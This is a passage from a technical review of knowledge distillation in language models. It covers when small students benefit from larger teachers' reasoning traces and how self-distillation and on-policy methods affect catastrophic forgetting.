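The student can forget in all three arrangements. Hinton and colleagues' small networks started untrained, so they had no abilities to forget, but today's students are pretrained models with general abilities. Gu and colleagues therefore added ordinary next-token training on general text to preserve their students' performance on standard benchmarks. Distillation can weaken an ability even when a better teacher for it is available. When Liang and colleagues trained a student on the answers of six specialists, its average score rose slightly, but its general reasoning score fell from 75.3 to 73.5. A basic on-policy version protected general reasoning but lowered the score on business tool-use tasks from 72.9 to 69.3.

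## When a small student keeps the teacher's reasoning

A small model trained on a larger model's worked solutions can learn to solve problems it used to get wrong, but in several recent experiments, such students ended up worse than before training.

*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration that a small model can learn from a larger model's reasoning. T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, scored 8.1% on GSM8K after training on answers alone and 22.0% after training on solutions written by PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. PaLM itself scored 56.9%. Training on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K raised the student to 19.9%, so most of the gain came from learning to write out steps, and only about 2 points came from the teacher.

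The method spread in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek had trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how close three small Qwen3 models came to the accuracy of their teacher, Qwen3-8B, after on-policy distillation. In one set of runs, teacher and student reasoned at length before answering, and in the other they had no separate reasoning phase. The table gives average accuracy on competition problems from AIME 2026 and AMC 2023 and on 200 GSM8K problems, with the share of the teacher's accuracy in brackets.

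| Model | Without a reasoning phase | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 8B | 59.5% | 85.7% |
| Student, 4B | 54.9% (92%) | 65.1% (76%) |
| Student, 1.7B | 44.0% (74%) | 39.2% (46%) |
| Student, 0.6B | 32.8% (55%) | 29.4% (34%) |

The teacher is much better when it reasons at length, but only the 4B student benefited from that. The two smaller students scored higher when they learned from the weaker version of the teacher. The comparison is imperfect because only the long-reasoning students had first gone through SFT on a few thousand short solutions.

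Distillation mainly made the students more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. At most an eighth of each student's improvement came from problems it had never solved in 32 or 48 attempts.

### Long solutions and strong teachers

Li, Yue and colleagues (*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, 2025) trained ten students on solutions to problems from the MATH training set. They compared long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview, which often revisits earlier steps, with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also compared a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, with a small one, Qwen2.5-3B. The gaps below are percentage-point differences in the student's average score on five mathematics tests.

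| Student | Long minus short solutions | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights learned more from short solutions, and students with 7 billion or more learned more from long ones. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The pattern for teacher size is weaker, because only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher.

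Several of these gaps are too small to mean much. AIME 2024, one of the five tests, has 30 problems, so solving one more raises the average by 0.7 points. Li and colleagues also used full fine-tuning for the smaller students and LoRA for the largest, which may explain part of the 32B model's large gain. This difference in training can't explain why the gap changes sign between 3B and 8B, because all of those students had full fine-tuning.

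Li and colleagues suspect that small students have too little mathematical knowledge to learn from elaborate reasoning. The gap in results between training on long and short solutions was much smaller for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics than for the general model of the same size, which supports this explanation. The choice of long-reasoning teacher also mattered for some students. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 40.3% after learning from QwQ but 33.5% after learning from a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, while Llama-3.2-3B scored almost the same with either teacher.

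### Comparing students with their earlier scores

Li and colleagues compared the students with one another only after training. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiments with the same data and included the scores from before training. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse at mathematics. The learnability gap in this experiment therefore mostly reflected differences in how much each kind of text harmed the students' performance.

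Other strong students have lost even more. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports four distillation runs with Qwen students that could already reason at length. The 4B model's accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 77.1% to 37.6% in one run and to 26.2% in another. The 8B model's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 39.1% and 31.8% in the other two.

The missing baseline also made Mix Distillation, a remedy proposed by Li and colleagues, look better than it was. The method combines long and short solutions, or solutions from a large and a small teacher. The mixed runs used larger batches, so they updated the weights a tenth as often as the ordinary runs. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave ordinary distillation the same batch size, it matched or beat the mixture. Fewer updates probably did less damage, which fits the earlier evidence on learning rates.

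Kajitsuka and colleagues also changed which examples the students learned from. Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers solved, which sensibly isolates the effect of how each teacher writes. But a company choosing a teacher would keep every problem the teacher solved, and a stronger teacher solves more.

Kajitsuka and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks such as sorting words and working out dates. To give distillation a chance of helping, they picked the 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. The table gives average accuracy for four students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

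| Teacher | Trained on problems both teachers solved | Trained on all problems this teacher solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small (14B) | 65.7% | 67.5% |
| Large (72B) | 64.3% | 68.0% |
| Short solutions | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Long solutions | 66.1% | 69.1% |

The small teacher looks better than the large one when the students train only on problems both teachers solved, but the large teacher is slightly ahead when each contributes everything it solved. Restricting the data to shared problems discards correct examples, which hurt the students' performance more than choosing the worse teacher did.

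Students' scores differed most when one teacher supplied many more correct examples than the other. In a bracket-completion task, the large teacher supplied 90 examples and the small one 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When both teachers' examples covered the same 44 problems, the difference was about 3 points.

The learnability gap remained. In the comparison of teacher sizes, the smallest students still tended to do better with the smaller teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped. Long solutions put the smallest students at a disadvantage on only 2 of 10 tasks. Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the stronger teacher is the better choice when the teachers differ a lot in accuracy, and their results support this. When the teachers are close in accuracy, trying both is worthwhile. Most of these results come from single runs with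 about 100 test questions per task, so the counts are approximate.

A developer can also use the 30-point threshold to decide, with little compute, whether to distil at all. The developer gives the teacher and the untrained student the same few worked examples in the prompt and compares their scores. The gap was below 30 points on every mathematics test, and distillation did not help there. On three BBH tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points, it helped some students and harmed others.

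### How a student can beat its teacher

A student is usually worse than its teacher overall but may answer some questions better. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*, used this to work out when a small student can outperform its teacher in a specialised field.

Suppose a medical test has 100 questions. The student tends to do better on 40 of them, getting 34 right to the teacher's 28. The teacher gets 54 of the other 60 right, and the student gets 45. In total, the student scores 79 and the teacher 82. If distillation raises the student's 45 to 50 without changing its 34, the student wins by 84 to 82. If copying the teacher also lowers the 34 to 30, the student scores 80 and still loses.

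This much is simple bookkeeping and holds for any two models. Feng and colleagues add a bound on the deficit. The student is sure to match or beat the teacher if its advantage $A$ satisfies

$$A \;\ge\; \frac{C}{n^{\alpha}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples on which the teacher is better, $C$ depends on the complexity of the student, and $\alpha$ is how fast the student learns from the teacher. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the deficit that would remain even with unlimited data, because the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Nobody knows these constants for a real model, so the bound can't predict which student will perform better. It does suggest that training should aim to shrink the deficit and protect the advantage.

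For the first aim, Feng and colleagues save copies of the teacher at intervals during its own fine-tuning, and the student learns from a sequence of them. At each stage the method picks the copy $j$ with the lowest value of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{best}}\,\|\,P_j) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_j)$$

where $P_{\text{best}}$ is the best teacher copy and $Q$ the current student. The first term favours copies that are nearly as good as the best one, and the second favours copies that the student can easily imitate. Early in training the second term matters more, so the student usually starts with an easier teacher. Feng and colleagues call this Scheduled Checkpoint Distillation.

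To protect the student's strengths, they fine-tune a separate copy of the student on the correct answers and compare its loss $L_S$ on each example with the teacher's loss $L_T$. The weight on copying the teacher is

$$w = \frac{L_S}{L_S+L_T}$$

and the remaining $1-w$ goes to learning the correct answer directly. With a student loss of 0.9 and a teacher loss of 0.3, $w$ is 0.75, and with the losses reversed it is 0.25. Both models have already trained on these examples, so a low loss may reflect memorisation rather than skill.

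Feng and colleagues tested the method on PubMedQA, which has questions about medical abstracts, and on five Japanese medical tasks. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Scores are accuracy, except for finding medical terms, which is scored by F1.

| Task | Fine-tuned teacher | Fine-tuned student | Ordinary distillation | Scheduled and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 54.7% | 39.4% | 45.3% | 52.3% |
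| PubMedQA | 79.2% | 73.8% | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Finding medical terms | 66.7% | 53.3% | 67.6% | 71.1% |
| Classifying adverse events | 81.3% | 62.9% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Cancer staging | 67.7% | 50.8% | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| Classifying diseases | 98.5% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The student clearly outperformed its teacher only at finding medical terms, a task on which ordinary distillation had already matched the teacher. It did worse than the teacher on exam questions and cancer staging. Still, it came close to a model almost three times its size and did far better than the same student fine-tuned on correct answers alone.

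The students' reported scores may be somewhat too high. Feng and colleagues kept each student's best-scoring copy and describe no separate validation set, so they may have chosen it using the test questions. They tuned the fine-tuning settings for the teacher and reused them for the student. The maximum length was 512 tokens, so the experiment shows little about long reasoning. They didn't measure what happened to general ability.

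### Students that do not stop writing

Within ten training steps, students in the long-reasoning runs of *Solving Without Stopping* began to leave out the marker that ends their reasoning. The share of the 0.6B student's responses that included the marker fell from 58% in the first five steps to 11% in the next five.

This happens because the teacher scores only tokens that the student has written, including the marker. The teacher usually gave a high probability to stopping where the student had stopped. But when a response ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability of stopping typically never rose above about one in ten million, so training gave the student no signal about a better place to stop.

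Training removed many of the stops that followed wrong answers. At the start, 52% of the 4B student's stops came after a correct answer, compared with only 4% for the 0.6B student, the smallest. Many of the 0.6B student's unfinished responses contained the correct value early on, but the student kept writing. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens did not prevent this failure to stop. Students trained without a reasoning phase continued to stop normally.

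Training on answers alone can cause a similar failure. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct solutions, mostly to medical and mathematics questions, from a Qwen teacher with 397 billion weights. They trained some students on the full solutions and others on only the answers, then measured accuracy on a broad set of tests.

| Student | Full solutions, full fine-tuning | Bare answers, full fine-tuning | Bare answers, LoRA |
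|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 55.0% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 18.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 0.1% | 39.0% |

After full fine-tuning on bare answers, the two Qwen students wrote up to the 8,192-token limit on almost every question, while the Llama student typically wrote two tokens. These were base models, which had not learned to answer questions in a chat, and Griot and colleagues suggest that they may need a different training set-up. The result is a reason to be wary of this particular recipe, but it does not prove that bare answers always ruin a model.

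Training on bare answers can teach very little even when it doesn't fail this badly. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B reached 30.1% on GSM8K after training on full solutions and 4.2% after training on answers alone. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 57.7% and 5.2%.

### Where students store the teacher's style

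Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, looked for long reasoning inside students with 0.5 to 1 billion weights. They used LoRA with rank 16, which changes each matrix along at most 16 directions. To vary the teacher gradually, they averaged the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions. As the short-answer model's share grew, the teacher largely stopped reasoning at length over a narrow range of proportions.

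Corrections that students learned from teachers before this switch shared roughly 5 to 8 of their 16 directions, and corrections from later teachers mostly lacked those shared directions. When Kim and colleagues removed them from students of the full reasoning model, words such as "wait" and "recheck" appeared at most a tenth as often. Average accuracy on problems from MATH-500 rose from 13.9% to 24.7%, and the average response shrank from 4,820 tokens to 1,075.

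But the same students had scored 26.9% before any training, so removing the directions only undid most of the harm that training had done. They had picked up the teacher's mannerisms but not its accuracy. Adding the shared directions to a short-answer student at double strength brought the mannerisms back, but the student then rarely finished a solution.

It is less certain that these directions store reasoning itself. In many of the student–teacher combinations, removing the strongest directions in the correction, or random ones, worked nearly as well. For two of the three teacher pairs, reasoning and solution length also fell together, so the directions may just make responses longer. Full fine-tuning may store the behaviour differently.

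### The price of specialising

In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) deliberately sacrificed their student models' general ability. They argued that a small model can't be good at everything, but that it could do mathematics better if its limited capacity were concentrated there. The students were versions of FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model, trained on about 130,000 correct GSM8K solutions generated by an OpenAI model.

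| Student | GSM8K | BBH, answering directly | BBH, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11B | 16.1% → 27.1% | 47.4% → 19.6% | 41.8% → 0.0% |
| 3B | 13.5% → 22.4% | 39.9% → 3.2% | 35.8% → 0.0% |
| 760M | 6.9% → 20.2% | 30.3% → 6.5% | 30.9% → 0.3% |
| 250M | 3.0% → 13.4% | 24.2% → 3.1% | 25.9% → 0.1% |

The 11B student gained 11 points in mathematics, but its score for reasoning through BBH tasks fell to zero. Guessing would score well above zero on many of those tasks, so the student had probably stopped writing recognisable answers and may have kept some of its reasoning ability.

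Later students have not always lost ability on other tasks. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's score rose from 34.9% to 42.3% on MMLU-Pro, from 24.5% to 32.7% on the science test GPQA, and from 17.7% to 21.5% on a programming test. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on average, though it lost 3 points on GPQA.

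*Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes a narrower distillation, in which students learned to discover a hidden rule by testing examples. After this training, the 8B students scored slightly lower on GSM8K, but the 32B student did not. Recent models start with much stronger general ability than FLAN-T5, which may help them keep it. However, neither study reports scores for instruction following or other languages, where Thede and colleagues found losses that standard tests had missed.

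### What a student and its training text need

The best solution length for a student depends on the student's size and also seems to depend on the amount of data. Griot and colleagues had other models rewrite the teacher's solutions at 9% to 14% of their original length. The full solutions gave the best overall accuracy for every student, even the one with 0.8 billion weights, which scored 53.2% with full solutions and 50.0% with the better of the two shortened versions. This appears to contradict Li and colleagues. One likely reason is that Griot and colleagues used about 283,000 solutions, while the students in the earlier comparison of long and short solutions had about 5,400.

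A student with 3 billion weights or fewer is a risky choice for long reasoning unless there is a lot of training text. Developers should compare long and short solutions under the token limit the finished model will have. With full solutions, Llama-3.1-8B often reached the limit before finishing and scored 67.1% in mathematics, against 70.2% with shortened ones. In medicine, shortening lowered the larger students' scores by 4.7 to 8.5 points, perhaps because medical solutions contain more facts and less repetition.

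The teacher's style needs testing separately from its accuracy, since students can lose ability by copying a stronger model that reasons in an unfamiliar way.

Broad coverage matters less for learning to reason than for learning facts. Yu and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems while keeping the total number of solutions roughly constant. Students trained on 500 problems with many solutions each did about as well as students trained on 16,000 problems with a few each. Students also improved after training only on problems they could already solve almost every time, so they must have been learning a way of working rather than new mathematics.

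Medicine and law also require facts that the student may not have. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student trained with reverse KL followed the teacher's steps in perfect order but got most of the individual facts wrong. The student learned the facts when it was trained with forward KL from the same teacher. Magister and colleagues saw a similar limit on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that rely on general knowledge. T5 scored 67.2% after training on PaLM's reasoning and 68.1% after training on answers alone. The training text for a specialised student should therefore cover the facts it will need, unless the finished model can look them up.

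Discarding solutions with wrong final answers may be unnecessary for mathematics. Yu and colleagues found that students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on correct ones. The wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which may have partly offset their errors. Adding 2,560 wrong solutions to 512 correct ones raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%, though the benefit shrank as correct solutions increased. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) also reports that students trained on unfiltered text did better than those trained only on correct solutions.

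A mathematics solution with one slip can still show the student how to break down a problem, but a medical explanation with a wrong dose could teach it that dose. In specialised fields, checking the facts themselves is safer, as the Canadian legal project did when it discarded quotes that did not match the statute. Correcting a solution that is sound except for one error keeps an example that a filter would throw away.

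## Distillation as a way to prevent or repair forgetting

A model seems to forget less when it learns from text it could have written itself, as in on-policy distillation. When distillation is used to prevent or repair forgetting, the teacher is usually an earlier copy of the student or the same model given extra help, so the method is worth the computation only if the student learns and retains enough.

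### Staying close to the original model

Suppose a model answers a dosage question correctly with a formula 30% of the time, correctly with a table 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 60%. Training it only on its own correct answers teaches it to use the formula 75% of the time and the table 25%. Training it instead on a textbook that always uses the table teaches it to do the same. Both trained models are always right, but the second has changed more. The KL divergence of the new predictions from the old ones is $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.30$ for the second model and $\ln(1/0.4)\approx0.92$ for the first, which is the lowest possible value for a model that is always right.

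Reinforcement learning resembles the first trainer because it makes the model's own successful answers more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward leads to the correct solution closest to the original model. They argue that this is why models forget less after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

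In one experiment, dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were trained with different settings on mathematics, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. As accuracy on the new task rose, general test scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most sharply after mathematics training.

To look for the cause, the researchers used a small image network that could classify clothes and handwritten digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different sets of labels were equally correct. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how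 they measured it. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

KL divergence and forgetting both tend to grow as training continues, so we would expect some correlation whatever the cause. A further experiment gives better evidence. It used ordinary SFT to train a network on the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the choice of labels mattered more than the training algorithm, at least in the toy setting.

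The evidence from language models is less consistent. In the attention-head study by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting despite a larger KL divergence, and on MedCalc a KL penalty did little to prevent forgetting. KL divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign, but keeping it low may not be enough to prevent forgetting.

### Fresh answers and stale ones

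*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the source of the training text affects forgetting. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers for the SFT runs, so those runs are off-policy distillation. The table gives the gain on the training task and then the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests, in percentage points. A negative loss means the average score rose.

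| Model | Training task | SFT on the teacher's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | +25.2 / 27.8 | +18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | +11.1 / 38.5 | +14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | +25.5 / 36.4 | +60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | +24.2 / 5.6 | +17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | +9.4 / 14.6 | +8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | +10.4 / 29.2 | +29.2 / −0.3 |

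SFT on Countdown also made Llama worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, its answers to chat requests beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. After SFT they never did, while after reinforcement learning they won 42.0% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the reinforcement learning method to see which one protected the models from forgetting. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama was trained on IFEval. With a simpler algorithm, which does not compare each answer with others to the same question, the models learned less but still forgot little in most cases. They conclude that the protection comes mainly from training on answers the current model has just written.

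Training on a model's own answers is not enough to prevent forgetting if those answers are out of date. In one variant, the original model wrote all the answers before training began, and the researchers kept the correct ones for SFT. After learning MMLU this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model's answers. The answers go out of date because training changes what the model would write. When Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the models matched or beat SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. This method is much simpler than full reinforcement learning, but it still requires a way to tell which answers are correct.

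The learning rate also affected forgetting. The small models trained at $10^{-4}$, ten times the rate that ruined Qwen2.5-3B on MedCalc. Lowering it to $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting in the runs that trained on the model's old answers, but the model learned less, even after ten passes.

These experiments also weaken the evidence linking forgetting to KL divergence, with a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. For the two smallest models, reinforcement learning always gave both the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But KL divergence was a poor guide to which kind of SFT data would cause more forgetting. In four of the six comparisons between the two kinds, the model with the higher KL divergence forgot less.

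Reinforcement learning protects old abilities even though it minimises a form of reverse KL, which favours concentrating on a few answers and so might be expected to abandon old behaviour quickly. Chen and colleagues examined this with bell curves in place of language models. When the model was a single curve, learning the new task meant moving the whole curve, and reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, reverse KL moved the new-task curve and left the old one almost untouched, while forward KL shifted some probability away from the old one. Even with two curves, reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already did.

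### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, but a hospital or law firm often has only examples written by experts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to learn from such examples using the model's own text. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), works as follows:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
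2. The teacher, which is nearly the same model, receives the question together with an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way.
3. The teacher reads the student's answer and gives its probabilities for every possible token at each position.
4. A training step moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's, and the process repeats with another question.

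The last step is a compromise between using a frozen teacher and using the current student as its own teacher. Training with a frozen teacher was stable, but the student learned less because the teacher did not improve along with it. When the current student was the teacher, small random changes fed back into training and made it unstable.

The method depends on the model making good use of the expert's answer. On a test of calls to software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 42% of the time without the expert's answer and 100% of the time with it. Copying could explain the perfect score, but the researchers also read 50 of the model's responses and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The model given the answer, which acts as the teacher, also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained by SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

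The table shows accuracy on the new task, followed by the average of six general tests.

| New task | Before training | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% / 65.5% | 66.2% / 53.4% | 70.2% / 64.5% |
| Calls to software tools | 42.9% / 65.5% | 63.2% / 56.0% | 70.6% / 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% / 65.5% | 35.5% / 60.2% | 40.2% / 65.4% |

The model learned more with SDFT on all three tasks, and its general average fell only slightly. The one sizeable loss within that average was on IFEval, where the score fell from 74.3% to 66.8% after the chemistry training. With SFT it fell to 35.3%.

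The comparison may somewhat understate how well SFT can do. The researchers tried no learning rate below $5\times10^{-6}$, and they chose the settings that did best on the new task. SFT at $10^{-6}$, the rate that protected models on MedCalc, might have narrowed the gap in forgetting, but the learning rate is less likely to explain why models trained with SDFT also learned the new tasks better.

In a longer test, one model learned the three tasks in turn. With SFT, its performance on each task dropped soon after it began the next, while with SDFT it kept the earlier skills as it learned new ones.

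SDFT also helped when the training data had no reasoning traces. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 31.2% on the medical questions before fine-tuning. SFT on answers alone lowered its accuracy to 23.5% and shortened its responses by about 30%, similar to the loss of reasoning that Twist and colleagues observed. SDFT on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept the responses nearly as long as before.

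The method can also teach facts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not been trained on. In this experiment, the teacher received the article as well as the answer.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
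| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. That SDFT taught facts seems to conflict with the finding that on-policy distillation teaches skills but not knowledge. A likely reason is that SDFT in practice uses forward KL, which also taught facts in the study that reported that finding. Putting the right article in the prompt still worked slightly better than any training.

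SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because it involves writing new answers during training. In one attempt to avoid the extra computation, the same teacher wrote the training text in advance. Training on this text worked better than SFT on the experts' answers but worse than SDFT, so the teacher's quality doesn't explain all of SDFT's benefit.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

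Distillation can also be used after a model has forgotten. Lu and coworkers at Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on the documents and then tried to restore what it had lost.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
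| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in chat answers written by the original Qwen3-8B, as a substitute for replay, clearly helped protect the model. They worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. But no proportion of chat data kept the full IFEval score, and LoRA didn't prevent the loss either.

To repair the damaged model, it was given general prompts from the Tulu 3 collection, and the original Qwen3-8B acted as teacher, grading each token of its answers. This stage did not use the company's documents. The IFEval score recovered to within 2 points of its original level, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose by 5 points. The teacher is very unlikely to have supplied that knowledge, since it scored only 18% on the same questions. More likely, the student had already learned the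 facts and became better at using them to answer questions.

Lu reports this repair only for the mixed model, which had lost 6 points, not for the one that had lost 40. IFEval was the only general test in the table, so the experiment does not show what happened to mathematics or code.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues compared SDFT with the same repair, using a wider set of tests. The repair raised the general average from 53.4% to 60.2% after chemistry training, from 56.0% to 63.7% after tool training and from 60.2% to 62.6% after medical training. The original average was 65.5%, so the repair recovered between 45% and 81% of the loss. New-task accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. The repair is useful for a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, although preventing the loss with SDFT worked better.

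Lu also tested using SFT to train a model on its own answers. Qwen3-32B generated answers to the Tulu 3 prompts and was then trained on them. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate.

For example, suppose a model predicts heads and tails with equal probability, and ten samples from it happen to contain six heads. SFT on those samples pushes the model towards 60% heads, and training on them again pushes it further. In on-policy distillation, a fixed teacher still assigns heads a probability of 50%, which corrects the drift. This may also partly explain why stale answers did so much harm in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

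Lu estimates that distillation can use 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning, but this figure comes from a separate mathematics experiment. Reinforcement learning first improved Qwen3-8B-Base over 70 steps. The improved model then served as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base, which matched its performance in fewer than ten steps. The estimate excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A repair doesn't require training a teacher because the earlier model already exists, but Lu did not measure how much compute reinforcement learning would need to restore the IFEval score.

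Developers now use similar repairs on large models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), several stages of reinforcement learning weakened some of GLM-5's earlier abilities, and a final round of distillation from an earlier copy of the model restored them.

### More forgetting than with reinforcement learning

Self-distillation looks less safe compared with reinforcement learning. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter and colleagues, January 2026) had introduced SDPO and reported better reasoning and more efficient training. As in SDFT, the student writes an answer and a better-informed copy of the model grades every token, but in SDPO the extra information can include feedback on the student's own attempt, such as an error message from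 its code.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that SDPO can teach one subject quickly. The original model solved 32.7% of a set of competition problems. After mathematics training, it solved 56.4% when trained with SDPO and a frozen teacher, and 44.7% when trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards whole answers.

The models were then trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. By the end, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model, and it had also become worse at logic and general knowledge. A version whose teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step collapsed during tool-use training and scored near zero from then on. The GRPO model's final scores were higher than the original model's in every category.

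Even after training on a single subject, performance usually improved on tasks very similar to the training data and was mostly unharmed on very different ones, but it fell most on tasks of intermediate similarity. Mathematics training with SDPO, for instance, lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%. Scholz and colleagues saw similar damage to nearby skills after translation training.

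The model's own text did not prevent this because the teacher decides which answer the student moves towards. In the dosage example, always being right required a KL divergence of at least 0.92. If the teacher has seen a solution that uses the table, it may push the student to use the table every time, which gives 2.30. Wang and colleagues prove that the total always splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{closest}}\,\|\,P_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_{\text{closest}})$$

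Here $P_0$ is the original model, $P_{\text{teacher}}$ is a model that matches the teacher, and $P_{\text{closest}}$ is the model closest to the original that has the teacher's success rate. In the example, the total of 2.30 is made up of a necessary 0.92 and an avoidable 1.39. The theorem shows that copying the teacher moves the model at least as far as necessary and usually further. Whether the extra movement causes forgetting depends on how closely forgetting is related to KL divergence, and the two were fairly loosely related in the experiments of Chen and colleagues.

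These results are consistent with those for SDFT, because Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues compared self-distillation with SFT, while Wang and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning. A model trained with self-distillation could easily forget less than one trained with SFT and more than one trained with GRPO. Only a test of all three on the same sequence of tasks would settle the order. For now, reinforcement learning looks like the safer choice when a program can check the answers, and SDFT is more attractive when there are only written examples.

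Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by keeping the teacher frozen for ten steps at a time and then updating it in one jump. For the fast-moving teacher, this raised the average score on five tests after mathematics training from 65.3% to 71.8%. Averaging the weights of the trained and original models also recovered much of the lost science and logic ability, but reduced mathematics ability somewhat.

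### Which steps a new task overwrites

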